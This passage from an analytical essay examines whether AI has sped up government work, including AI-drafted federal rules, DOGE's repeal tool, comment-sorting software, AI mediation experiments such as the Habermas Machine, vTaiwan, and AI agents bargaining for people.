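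Governments had also done some of the thinking earlier. The SBA already had its loan program, and Commerce had years of practice with letters about chips. Counting only the days from the start of the crisis leaves out this work. With AI, governments could prepare in advance for far more emergencies, including many that never happen.

The fast cases are also not a representative sample, because people remember the highway that reopened in 12 days and forget the emergencies in which officials argued for months. Comparing decisions by the same office reduces this problem. S&P Global reported in July 2026 that Kessler's bureau, which had helped to shut down two AI models in a day, had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. The bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, so it may have been short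 of people. But it had added names for years without that money, so a change in what its leaders wanted is the more likely explanation.

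## What AI has changed where agencies already use it

In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation watched a demonstration of AI that writes regulations. The presenter said Google's Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work and staff could do the rest, according to ProPublica, which revealed the department's plan to use AI this way the next month. If the presenter is right, staff will spend far fewer hours on each regulation, but the total time it takes to issue one may not fall as sharply. Agencies that announce an AI tool tend to report only the hours it saves on one task.

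### A draft in 20 minutes

The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. The goal was to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for OIRA in 30 days.

At a demonstration, the presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed a few keywords into Gemini. The result looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the binding text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations. Gemini had written mostly preamble, which the presenter reportedly called "word salad", though a judge reviewing the rule would take the preamble more seriously.

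Meeting the 30-day goal would still save a lot of time. The FAA and the Secretary's office had the draft human space flight rule for 185 days before it went to OIRA. Cutting that to 30 days would have shortened the recorded process by about a quarter, from 633 days to 478. But the Secretary's office alone accounted for 57 of the 185 days, and a faster first draft would not have sped up its reply. Meeting the goal therefore depends less on Gemini drafting in 20 minutes than on senior officials clearing drafts within days. They might, since Zerzan said the president was very excited about the plan.

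An October 2025 memo from OIRA may save as much time as the software. OIRA promised to cut its maximum review time for deregulatory actions from 120 days to 28, or to 14 for repeals of rules considered unlawful, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*. A draft normally goes to OIRA twice, so the change could save up to six months, although many reviews already finished well within the old limit. The Department of Transportation stands to gain more than most agencies because it listed 230 deregulatory actions in the government's July 2026 agenda, the most of any agency according to American Action Forum's count in *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026).

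The plan is too recent to have produced a before-and-after comparison. ProPublica reported that the department had used AI to draft one FAA rule, which was still unpublished in January 2026. The four Transportation rules in GAO's 2009 study took an average of just over three years. At that pace, a rule begun during the demonstration would come out around the start of 2029.

Even then, the comparison will be difficult. In the year to January 2026, the department lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys. If its rulemaking slows, the departures may be the cause, and AI may have prevented a worse delay.

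### DOGE's estimate and the rules actually repealed

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led at first, wanted to run an AI tool over about 200,000 federal rules, find those that were neither necessary nor legally required, and end half of the total by January 2026, according to The Independent. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) tried the tool first.

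DOGE also offered HUD a tool called SweetREX, which ran mainly on Gemini models, according to a Wired report quoted in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* describes documents that presented elimination to HUD's legal and policy staff as "the default case". Such a default can save time even without AI, because people who want to keep a rule have to argue for it.

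DOGE estimated that repealing one section of a regulation took 36 staff hours, 30 for attorneys and six for policy analysts, and that its tool would cut this to 2.4 hours. The 36 hours were supposed to cover the whole rulemaking, including public comments. Silver, in *AI for Federal Rulemaking*, found the saving optimistic but was more startled by the 36-hour estimate. He worked at the CFPB for more than 12 years and helped write a 2013 rule on how lenders pay their loan officers. That rule took seven attorneys and economists more than a year of nearly full-time work, or over 10,000 hours.

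The two figures are not directly comparable, because DOGE counted single sections and Silver described a whole rule. Silver accepts that a much smaller team could write a repeal, but repeals have complications too. If the CFPB deleted the ban on tying a loan officer's pay to a loan's interest rate, a much stricter provision in the underlying statute would automatically apply. Someone has to notice this and decide what lenders should do instead.

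By DOGE's estimate of 2.4 hours per rule, ending 100,000 rules would take 240,000 hours, or a year's work for about 130 people. The government had far more lawyers than that. If the estimate was right and labor was the main obstacle, DOGE should have come close to its goal.

It did not. OIRA's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192* gives the official count. An independent audit by McLaughlin and Rozinsky covers the administration's first 365 days, and its abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *McLaughlin & Rozinsky on When Regulatory Metrics Disagree* (2026). American Action Forum tracks published rules with a measurable economic effect. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reports on the plan that the White House released in July.

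| What each figure counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rules DOGE wanted to end | By January 2026 | About 100,000 |
| Deregulatory actions of every kind (OIRA) | First eight months | 646 |
| Deregulatory actions that changed the Code of Federal Regulations (OIRA) | First eight months | 218 |
| Final rules that reduced burdens (McLaughlin and Rozinsky) | First 365 days | 481 |
| Deregulatory rules with a measurable economic effect (American Action Forum) | October 2025 to July 2, 2026 | 70 |
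| Rules the White House planned to target (Revell) | July 2026 plan | 702 |

These counts use different units, and a single action can delete many sections, so McLaughlin and Rozinsky also measured the text itself. Over the first year, the number of restrictive terms in the Code, such as "shall" and "must", fell by 0.56 percent. Even a small drop is unusual, since the annual count has fallen in only six of 55 years. But DOGE was aiming for about 50 percent. The same audit found 671 final rules that increased burdens and 481 that reduced them.

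Many of the official actions were also easy ones. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) points out that 428 of the 646 were guidance documents, policy letters and internal materials. Most of the other 218 concerned already obsolete programs, such as tobacco programs Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier. AI is well suited to finding obsolete text in a huge code, and hardly anyone objects to deleting such text. The counts do not record which actions used AI.

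The shortfall shows that 2.4 hours was a poor guide to how fast the government could repeal rules, but it doesn't show what slowed repeal. If Silver is right about the hours, agencies may still have been short of lawyers because the software did only the easiest part of the work. Opposition probably mattered too. The GW center notes that established companies sometimes quietly defend rules that keep out competitors. DOGE, the goal's main sponsor, also disbanded before its own deadline.

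### Reading public comments

AI should help most with public comments, because agencies can receive enormous numbers of them and much of the work is sorting. Silver worked on the CFPB's 2017 rule on payday loans, which drew more than 1.4 million comments and required many contractors to process them. He thinks AI could do the first sorting and summarizing. It could also write most of the report the CFPB must publish after consulting small businesses, which largely follows a template.

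Reading the comments on the payday rule instantly would have saved at most a year, because the comment period closed in October 2016 and the CFPB issued the final rule a year later. Lenders then sued, new leaders at the CFPB repealed the central part of the rule in 2020, and companies did not have to comply with the rest until March 2025.

The UK government has published more detailed figures on Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations into themes. Its first live test, in 2025, was on a Scottish consultation that drew more than 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials who read the same responses reached nearly identical results, according to the government. Consult later sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, at a cost of £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

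At two minutes per response, one person would have needed almost 1,700 hours to read them all, so Consult saved a great deal of labor. But human checking already took 22 of the 24 hours, so a faster model would have helped very little.

The government estimated that Consult could save 75,000 days of work a year across about 500 consultations. That is 150 days per consultation, so a team of five could finish about six weeks sooner. This is one of the clearest cases where saving hours could also bring a decision forward, if ministers are ready to make it. It would do little to speed up the water review's best-known recommendation, abolishing the industry's regulator, because that requires an act of Parliament.

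US agencies are developing similar tools, but missing a comment is more serious for them because they must answer every significant point. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) worries that an agency could be sure a summary was complete only by reading all the comments again, which would cancel the saving. He suggests testing the software on past rulemakings, where staff have already found the important comments, or checking its work on a sample of new comments. Testing on past rulemakings seems practical because an agency could do it once for each tool instead of once for each rule.

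### Drug reviews, patents and permits

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa. When the agency announced its plans that spring, it quoted a reviewer who said AI had cut some tasks from three days to minutes. The reviewer was describing those tasks, not the time to approve a drug. A few weeks after the launch, some employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that did not exist, so they had to check its work.

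Saving three days in the middle of a ten-month FDA review may not lead to an earlier decision. Carpenter and colleagues found that the agency's approvals bunch up just before its deadlines. A reviewer who finishes early may also move to another file while the first one waits for a colleague. If AI saved time for every specialist on a drug, the agency could reply weeks or months earlier, but its managers would have to choose to do so.

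It will also be hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from Elsa, because in the same month the FDA announced a program that could speed up approvals even without AI. The program aims to decide on selected drugs within one to two months. Companies submit parts of the application early, and experts from several offices discuss the application at a single meeting instead of passing it from office to office.

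GAO reported that as the patent office expanded its AI search tools, its backlog of first decisions shrank but the average wait for a final decision grew.

A US Energy Department laboratory has been developing PermitAI, a set of tools for environmental permitting that search earlier reviews and help handle public comments. Earlier reviews are useful because a new power line often crosses the same kind of land as an older one. But agencies were already completing environmental impact statements faster before they could have used such tools, so a fair test would compare similar projects with and without PermitAI and measure the whole time from application to final permit.

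### The time it takes to check

Checking AI's work limits how much an agency's lawyers can finish, just as it limits a patent examiner. Ascher argues that an agency should use AI only as much as its staff can properly review, the way a manager reviews a junior employee's work.

A lawyer can check an AI's claim that a rule complies with one court decision by reading that decision. To check a claim that the rule complies with every relevant decision, the lawyer has to search for exceptions, which can take as long as the original research. Ascher recommends against using AI where checking its output takes about as much effort as doing the work.

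In *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry (2026) thinks this would be the usual case. Skerry argues that staff would have to verify each item of evidence and look for anything the AI had missed, which would probably take longer than having experts assemble the evidence themselves. The paper was written for Public Citizen, which opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, and it gives no measurements. The claim seems too broad given the 22 hours of checking in the UK. It is more plausible for a technical rule in which one missing study could change the standard than for sorting comments by theme.

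Better models make fewer mistakes, but an agency can safely check their work less only if it knows how often its model is wrong on that kind of work. It also needs people who can recognize an error. Mike Horton, the Transportation Department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the use of Gemini to having a high school intern write the rules. The department has lost more than 100 attorneys, so it has fewer people to supervise the model's work.

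Some officials expect to drop much of this checking. At an AI summit in January 2026, Justin Ubert of the Federal Transit Administration said that many people see humans as a "choke point", and predicted that humans would eventually just monitor AI systems dealing with each other. That would remove the limit Ascher describes, but it would make it harder for an agency to convince a judge that someone there had considered the objections.

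### Reasons, lawsuits and purchasing

US courts expect an agency to give its real reasons. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because it found the Commerce Department's explanation contrived. AI makes contrived reasons easy to produce. *Ticking the Boxes* gives the example, in Aida, of an official who tells an AI to "rebut and reject all critical comments". A junior employee with the same instruction might have doubts while writing and persuade a manager to change the rule, whereas the AI would probably just finish the draft.

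The agency would get its reply sooner but could lose more time later. If a court saw the prompt, opponents could use it as evidence that the agency had never considered their comments. Silver expects judges to have little patience for thinly reasoned rules, even when the agency was in a hurry.

AI could also prevent some losses in court. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Federal Trade Commission rule on car sales because the commission had not published an advance notice before its proposal. A tool that compared each rule with the required steps could have flagged the risk. But the commission argued that this step was not required, so a warning might not have changed its decision.

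The National Student Legal Defense Network, an advocacy group, says the Education Department appears to have used AI to review and answer public comments, and sued in October 2025 to find out how much. Skerry cites the case in arguing for disclosure. Such a lawsuit does not by itself delay a rule, but a court could send the rule back to the agency if it found serious errors in the AI's work.

Agencies also have to buy the software and get it approved for government data. Security reviews, training and connecting the software to old databases delay agencies more than price does, since in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for the first year. An agency can also lose a tool for reasons unrelated to how well it works. When the president told agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, any office that had built its procedures around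 Claude had to plan for a replacement.

### Comments and applications written by AI

The public has access to AI too. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, had a language model write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Medicaid in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and in a test, people could not tell them from human ones. Weiss then told officials what he had done and withdrew the comments.

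A large number of letters need not slow an agency down much, because it has to answer each distinct point rather than each writer. If a thousand letters all object to the cost of new brakes, the agency can answer them with one reply, and software is good at grouping them. It is much harder to deal with a thousand letters that raise different technical objections, which until recently only a well-funded opponent could have produced.

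Suppose AI drafts the agency's reply to each objection, and a lawyer needs 15 minutes to check it. Checking replies to 200 significant objections takes 50 hours, and checking replies to 2,000 takes 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of full-time work for one lawyer. Opponents can add objections faster than the lawyer can check replies, so the agency's own AI does not remove the delay. The agency could assign more lawyers, or courts could take a narrower view of which points are significant.

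Aida describes the extreme case, in which AI writes both the comments and the replies, and nobody on either side gives them much thought. The agency would have fully followed the procedure without the public having any influence on the rule.

Applicants who write their applications with AI could make each one much faster to process. Permit offices lose a lot of time returning incomplete forms, and an applicant whose software catches a missing drawing may need to submit only once. Whether the office gets faster overall depends on how many more people apply once applying is easy.

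### Old procedures and new tools

People who expect AI to speed up government can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that most of these deployments are less than two years old, while an important rule can take three years or more. We shouldn't yet expect finished rules to arrive much sooner, but an early effect should appear in proposed rules.

There are faint signs that AI has sped up the drafting of rules. Leahey (2026), in *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed*, reports that agencies published 142 proposed rules in September 2026, up from 127 a year earlier, while final rules fell from 239 to 216. We would expect this pattern if drafting had sped up but the later steps had not. But one month is very little data, and an administration in its second year may propose more rules regardless of AI.

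The government's own agenda is no clearer. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) counts 2,518 active rulemakings, about 400 more than in the 2025 edition, with 1,437 of them at the proposal stage. Completed actions fell from 910 to 628, but these totals include withdrawn rules, and a new president usually withdraws many of the last one's proposals, so the drop may be a poor measure of speed. Completed rules with the largest economic effects rose from 40 to 64, according to Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting*.

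Defenders also argue that agencies are using AI within procedures designed for human labor. When factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they gained little until they rearranged their machines, which had been positioned to connect to the old drive shaft. An agency makes a similar mistake when it uses AI to write a 200-page preamble that the public then uses AI to summarize.

Aida partly agrees. She thinks the duty to answer comments improves rules because people learn from having to explain themselves, and that AI may not benefit in the same way. If AI eventually helps decide what a rule should require, for example by predicting which drugs are too dangerous, she would add other checks, such as having computer scientists review the model or making the agency run standard tests on it. These checks might be much faster than reading a million comments.

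She also sees a way AI could keep the old procedures in place. Critics have long argued that notice and comment takes too much of agencies' time. Once software can do most of the paperwork, that argument weakens, and Congress has less reason to change the law. Agencies would then spend fewer hours on each rule, but the comment periods, reviews and waiting times would be as long as before.

The usual 60-day comment period is a recommendation in an executive order, so a president could shorten it to 30 days without asking Congress. AI might make a shorter period fairer than it would once have been, since a small trucking company could now understand a long proposal in an afternoon. Replacing the duty to answer comments with tests of an AI model could save much more than those 30 days, but it would require a new statute or for courts to read the old one very differently.

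## Whether AI can speed up agreement and consent

In the apartment building with the failing boiler, the owners' vote was the binding constraint, but cognitive labor could have made the vote happen sooner. Two owners refused to pay at the first meeting. Suppose one had just lost a job and the other suspected that the treasurer's cousin sold boilers. A neighbor with enough time could have learned their reasons that same evening, worked out installments for the first owner, collected independent quotes for the second, and asked the association to call a special meeting.

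People who expect AI to speed up governments can therefore reply that getting consent takes cognitive labor too. It involves finding out what people want, finding terms they can accept, explaining the proposal, building trust and authorizing the decision. AI can already do much of the finding and explaining. It is less clear how far AI can build trust, and the owners must still cast the votes themselves.

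### Finding out what people want

AI can be better than people at working out what each side in a dispute cares about. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested a system that talks to the parties before a mediation begins. Its typical error in guessing their priorities was 36 percent smaller than human mediators' error. The parties reported similar gains in trust and confidence whether they prepared with the AI or with a person. The comparison covered only preparation, so it does not show whether better guesses lead to faster settlements.

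AI can also misrepresent what people say. Volunteers at vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project, used AI to remove offensive wording from comments on an anti-fraud law. One comment contained a Mandarin word that can mean an ordinary driver or someone who withdraws money for a fraud gang. According to People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*, the AI replaced it with "Basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused the other participants. vTaiwan now has participants vote on whether AI summaries describe their views correctly, which is a sensible check but takes up their time.

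### Experiments on finding terms people accept

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on AI mediation, which involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

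Participants usually worked in groups of five. Each privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the leading statements. Participants ranked them and criticized the winner, and the AI wrote new versions for another vote.

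In 75 of the groups, people compared the AI's statements with those of a participant who could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. They preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time. In other groups, mediation brought people's views closer together. The share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent in the first set of trials, and by similar amounts in two more. Groups that only read each other's opinions, without mediation, did not move closer together.

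The benefit may come from this way of mediating rather than from AI. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found that views converged similarly when the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

They also ran a small online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions, including those on the minimum wage and the number of people in prison. It did not move on Brexit, presumably because participants had heard both sides for years.

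The AI wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. But a round of discussion still took about 15 minutes. People spent almost all of that time writing, reading and ranking, so even an instant mediator would hardly have shortened the round.

Agreeing to a statement is also easier than agreeing to a policy. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes their disagreement. Two senators could sign a paragraph saying that better brakes save lives and cost small firms money, then vote on opposite sides. Volpe, a critic cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), argues that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

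*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports on 164 simulated disputes in which a person played an online seller and an AI other than the mediator played a customer who claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. The person could earn up to $3 extra for a good deal, but nothing extra if either side walked away.

The AI mediator did many of the things a good mediator should. It suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for inexperienced human mediators. Sellers' messages became less angry, fearful or sad after it stepped in, which did not happen with the human mediators. Yet someone walked away from 47 percent of the disputes it mediated, compared with 54 percent with no mediator and 58 percent with a human one. With only 50 to 59 disputes in each group, the differences in walkaway rates could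 easily be due to chance.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which groups of three discussed how to divide money among charities. Their answers determined which charities received $7,200 in donations, and groups that agreed more had more influence on the split. The larger study, with 675 people, compared discussions with and without an AI facilitator. The facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, although participants preferred having it.

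| Experiment | What depended on agreement | Effect of AI on agreement | Evidence on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | No decision | Groups became less divided | AI drafts faster than people, but no measure of time to agreement |
| Hale and Gratch | A bonus of up to $3 | No clear change in how many disputes ended in a deal | No measure of time to agreement |
| Parisi and colleagues | The split of $7,200 in donations | No significant change | Every discussion had a five-minute limit |

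None of these experiments tested whether AI helps people reach a binding public decision sooner. AI affected agreement most clearly where nothing depended on the result, but the experiments differ in too many ways to attribute this to the stakes. Newer models might do better, since Tessler and colleagues used a model already dated in 2024 and Parisi and colleagues used small, fast ones. But participants in all three experiments could change their minds without angering a donor or losing an election.

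### What Taiwan did with the agreements it reached

vTaiwan has dealt with real legislation. Activists built it in 2015, after the government asked for a better way to hear from young people. It uses Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short comments but cannot reply to them. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which comments win support across the groups. This gives participants a reason to write comments that their opponents can accept.

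By late 2015, Taiwan's finance ministry had been trying for about four years to legalize online alcohol sales. Merchants wanted the change, but social groups feared that children would buy alcohol. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) reports that about 450 people began discussing the issue on vTaiwan in March 2016. Within weeks they had agreed that only a few websites should sell alcohol, and that buyers should pay by credit card and collect their orders at convenience stores. The government sent parliament a draft bill by late April.

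Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, said that each side turned out to be willing to give the other what it wanted. If so, the four-year deadlock came largely from a failure to find out what people wanted, and AI should be good at removing that kind of delay.

A new president then took office and withdrew every bill waiting for parliament's approval, and the alcohol bill never became law. Observers thought the president wanted a different agenda from the previous government's.

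Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation* reports that more than 4,500 people voted on 145 opinions in a consultation on Uber, and that Uber, taxi companies and officials then refined the results in a two-hour public meeting. The government adopted new regulations along similar lines.

By August 2018, vTaiwan reported on its website that 80 percent of the 26 cases listed there, or about 21, had led to "decisive government action". The figure is self-reported, and "decisive government action" does not necessarily mean that a law passed. The cases were mostly about the digital economy, where new businesses often had few established opponents. The government could refuse to discuss an issue on vTaiwan, and did not use it for the bitter disputes over pensions and labor law.

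According to the Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*, officials with power over an issue had to take part in the consultation. They did not have to follow the participants' recommendations, which is why Jason Hsu, a legislator who helped start the project, called it "a tiger without teeth". Making the results binding would solve that problem but would also give taxi companies a much stronger reason to fill the site with their own drivers.

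Volunteers now run vTaiwan without direct government support, and about 50 people attend a typical event. People Powered reports that the volunteers have no figures on how many policies they have shaped. AI has made their summaries and reports easier to produce, but the volunteers still have to persuade officials to read them.

### Letting AI agents bargain for people

AI mediators save the mediator's time, but participants still have to read, write and return for each round. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) see this demand on participants as the main limit on how far such mediation can grow. One way around it is for each person to send an AI agent to take part for them.

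*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), by Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, describes a society in which AI agents constantly bargain on people's behalf. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbor could make a private deal without regulation. In practice, finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal usually costs too much. Krier thinks AI could remove most of that cost.

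Suppose a child with asthma lives on a street that delivery trucks use. The family's AI agent sets a price for driving a diesel truck past the house, and the truck's agent either pays it or takes another route. The price falls to zero for ambulances. The city council doesn't have to debate a ban, and the price can change in seconds, while a ban might not change until another vote years later. This could save far more time than drafting the ban faster, because many disputes would never need a government decision.

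Agents can negotiate a payment only after someone has decided who owes whom. The trucking company pays if residents have a right to clean air, but residents pay the trucks to stay away if the trucks have a right to use the street. Krier accepts that agents cannot make this collective choice. He would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics, which would leave some of the hardest questions to the institutions he describes as slow and dysfunctional.

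Someone can also hold out for an absurd price. Krier suggests that homeowners facing a new development form a club, privately state the least they would accept, and make the developer a single offer. He argues that they would not benefit from exaggerating, because every member would receive the same amount.

That does not work if every owner has to agree. Suppose nine owners would accept $5,000 each and the tenth wants $100,000. Paying all ten the same amount would cost the developer $1 million, while paying each owner's minimum would cost $145,000. Under equal payment, everyone gets the tenth owner's price, so that owner can still gain by exaggerating. Krier would charge a fee to people who name extreme prices or reduce their voting weight. This could speed up the deal, but it would do so by weakening the tenth owner's veto, and someone would first have to persuade the owners to accept that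 rule.

Unequal wealth is another problem. A poor farmer whose family needs cash that week may accept a low price for the right to pollute the farm. A reader commenting on the essay at the Cosmos Institute worries that rich people will also have better agents, which could trick everyone else's. Krier would have governments pay for a basic agent for everyone, much as they pay for public defenders, and would give each person an equal vote on matters such as a neighborhood's character. Subsidized agents could narrow the gap in bargaining skill, but the farmer would still lack the savings to refuse a bad offer. People would also still have to decide which matters to settle by votes and which by money.

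A government can also break its side of a bargain, because no higher authority can make it comply. Krier hopes public records would make breaking a bargain more embarrassing. There was a public record of the negotiations over Taiwan's alcohol rules, but the new government withdrew the bill anyway.

### Who may consent for whom

Low and colleagues built Habermolt, a website where people's AI agents hold discussions without them. An agent interviews its user, stores the answers, joins discussions when it assesses that it has enough information, and ranks possible group statements. Users can correct their agents later, and a weekly email shows them one of their agent's recent actions to check.

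The agents sounded more like each other than their users did. The average similarity between opinions in the same discussion was 0.745 for those that agents wrote on their own and 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began their opinion with the same words. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. Still, a group of agents might agree quickly because they run on similar models, even if their users disagree.

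People also change their priorities as they negotiate. When Hale and Gratch asked participants to restate their priorities after the dispute, the answers matched the earlier ones only moderately, with a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. An agent that had perfectly learned someone's priorities before a negotiation could therefore make a deal that the person would reject by the end of it.

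A user can let an AI agent buy a parking space within a set spending limit. But a senator cannot delegate a vote, even to an aide who negotiated every clause of the bill.

US agencies may face a similar limit. Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the law plausibly requires officials to think a rule through themselves. They doubt DOGE's plan would have met that standard, since the plan allowed a person 12 minutes to review each AI-written proposal to repeal a rule.

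Authorizing a decision does not have to take long, however. In GAO's study, SEC commissioners voted within weeks of receiving each draft. The Commerce Department shut off two AI models in an evening. Most of the delay comes earlier, while the people with authority are deciding whether to use it.

### Making expert decisions easier to understand

AI might also let governments skip some procedures. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that many procedures exist because courts, Congress and the public cannot easily judge the work of experts. During a case about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A judge who cannot tell whether a railroad's rates are reasonable can at least check that the regulator held a hearing and kept a record.

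Each added procedure makes a particular decision easier to check, but together the procedures make government slower and harder to follow. Caputo calls this the "scrutability tax" and gives the example of the EPA's long effort to tighten its soot standard.

AI could let outsiders examine an agency's decision directly. A judge could ask which assumption mattered most for a new brake standard, and a small trucking company could see what would happen if the brakes cost a third more. If outsiders could rely on the answers, agencies might not need to write as much to prove that they had considered everything. One audit of an agency's AI could cover hundreds of decisions. Caputo proposes that agencies document and audit the AI they use, and that courts defer more to agencies that do this well.

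But opponents often understand a proposal well. A company may oppose a soot standard because it has read the analysis and knows it would have to spend $50 million on filters. In 2019, many Democrats in Congress understood the mistake about shop renovations without AI's help, but refused to fix it unless they got something in return.

Caputo's history includes a similar case. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate railroads, and the commission tried to set their rates. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not clearly given it that power. Congress granted the power in 1906. A clearer explanation of the rates would not have helped during those nine years, because the commission lacked the authority to set them. Caputo acknowledges that politics also shaped these events, and does not claim that the difficulty of understanding experts fully explains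 them.

The argument works best for procedures that make up for outsiders' lack of expertise, such as long written explanations. It is weaker for procedures that let people fight decisions that would hurt them. Even where AI makes a procedure unnecessary, Congress or the courts would still have to agree to drop it.

### Whether procedure earns acceptance

Defenders of lengthy procedures say people accept decisions they dislike if they think the process was fair. The psychologist Tom Tyler found support for this in interviews with Chicago residents, which he described in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). People who thought the police and courts had treated them fairly tended to see those institutions as more legitimate, even when the result went against them.

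In *The Procedure Fetish*, the law professor Bagley (2019) thinks administrative lawyers take this argument much too far. Bagley accepts that procedures can help to preserve legitimacy and keep industries from controlling their regulators, but argues that they do so less directly than lawyers assume and may instead reduce legitimacy and give industries more control. In an essay for the Niskanen Center, Bagley adds that nobody can prove that relaxing a rule will not damage legitimacy, so the argument can defend almost any procedure. Blaming every delay on a lack of political will has the same weakness, since that can't be disproved either.

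Tyler and Bagley can both be right, because a fair process need not be long. The owner of a trucking company might feel more fairly treated by a one-page answer after a month than by a paragraph deep in a preamble three years later. If so, governments could drop some procedures even without AI, and AI could help by improving the quick answers. Researchers would have to test this for each procedure, for example by comparing how often people sue or fail to comply after a short process and after a long one.

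People can also feel that a process is fair when it is not. In the charity experiment, Parisi and colleagues found that participants liked AI facilitators mainly because they seemed inclusive, but found no evidence in surveys or transcripts that people had taken part more equally. The AI shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions.

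Survey experiments suggest that people accept AI more readily when it helps politicians make decisions than when it makes them alone. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge decisions by politicians, by AI, or by both together. People tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They rated the process and results of joint decisions about as highly as those of decisions by politicians alone, but thought politicians alone left more room for citizens to take part.

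People may be wary even when AI only runs the discussion. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch gave 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of the same tasks with either AI or humans in charge. People were less willing to join the AI version and expected its discussion to be worse. As *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) points out, such a survey does not test what the AI produces. People who had used AI mediators in the experiments often liked them, so some of this reluctance may fade with experience. A survey also can't show whether people would sue over a real decision or refuse to obey it.

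### Telling useful delay from waste

Some delays give people time to object, organize, vote or change their minds. Others help nobody, as when a finished rule sits unread on a manager's desk for two months. During a 60-day comment period, a truck owner can hear about the proposal, find 40 others with the same problem and pay for an engineer to test the brakes, though the period may look just as idle from inside the agency. AI can explain the proposal to all of them in an afternoon, but it cannot make them all notice it right away or trust each other within a day or two.

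A delay can be partly useful and partly avoidable. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how patients, doctors and advocates in the United States helped redesign the system that decides who gets a donated kidney. Many doctors and patient groups praised the result, but it took 20 years. Repeated rounds of feedback probably made the system fairer. People are unlikely to have needed two decades to say what they thought, though, and patients were waiting for kidneys the whole time.

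The effort of objecting can also be useful because, as another reader of Krier's essay points out, effort can reveal how much a person cares. A truck owner who spends a weekend writing to NHTSA probably cares a lot about brakes. Once AI can write the letter in a few seconds, the agency learns less from it and may need another way to find out who would be hurt.

Opponents can use the same time to block a good rule, so the length of a delay does not show whether it was worthwhile. It helps to look at how people used the time. If comments regularly lead an agency to change its rules, the comment period has some value. If drafts wait months for a signature and come back unchanged, as the human space flight rule did from OIRA, the agency could probably shorten that wait without denying anyone a chance to be heard.

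The legally required waiting periods that protect the public take up only a small part of a rulemaking that lasts years. A government could keep all of them and still act much faster if most of the remaining time is waste rather than necessary bargaining.

Elections are harder to fit into a faster government. If a government made ten times as many major decisions in a four-year term, voters would still have only one election to judge them all. A voter who liked the new brake standard and hated the new pension law would have to weigh them against each other, along with hundreds of other decisions.
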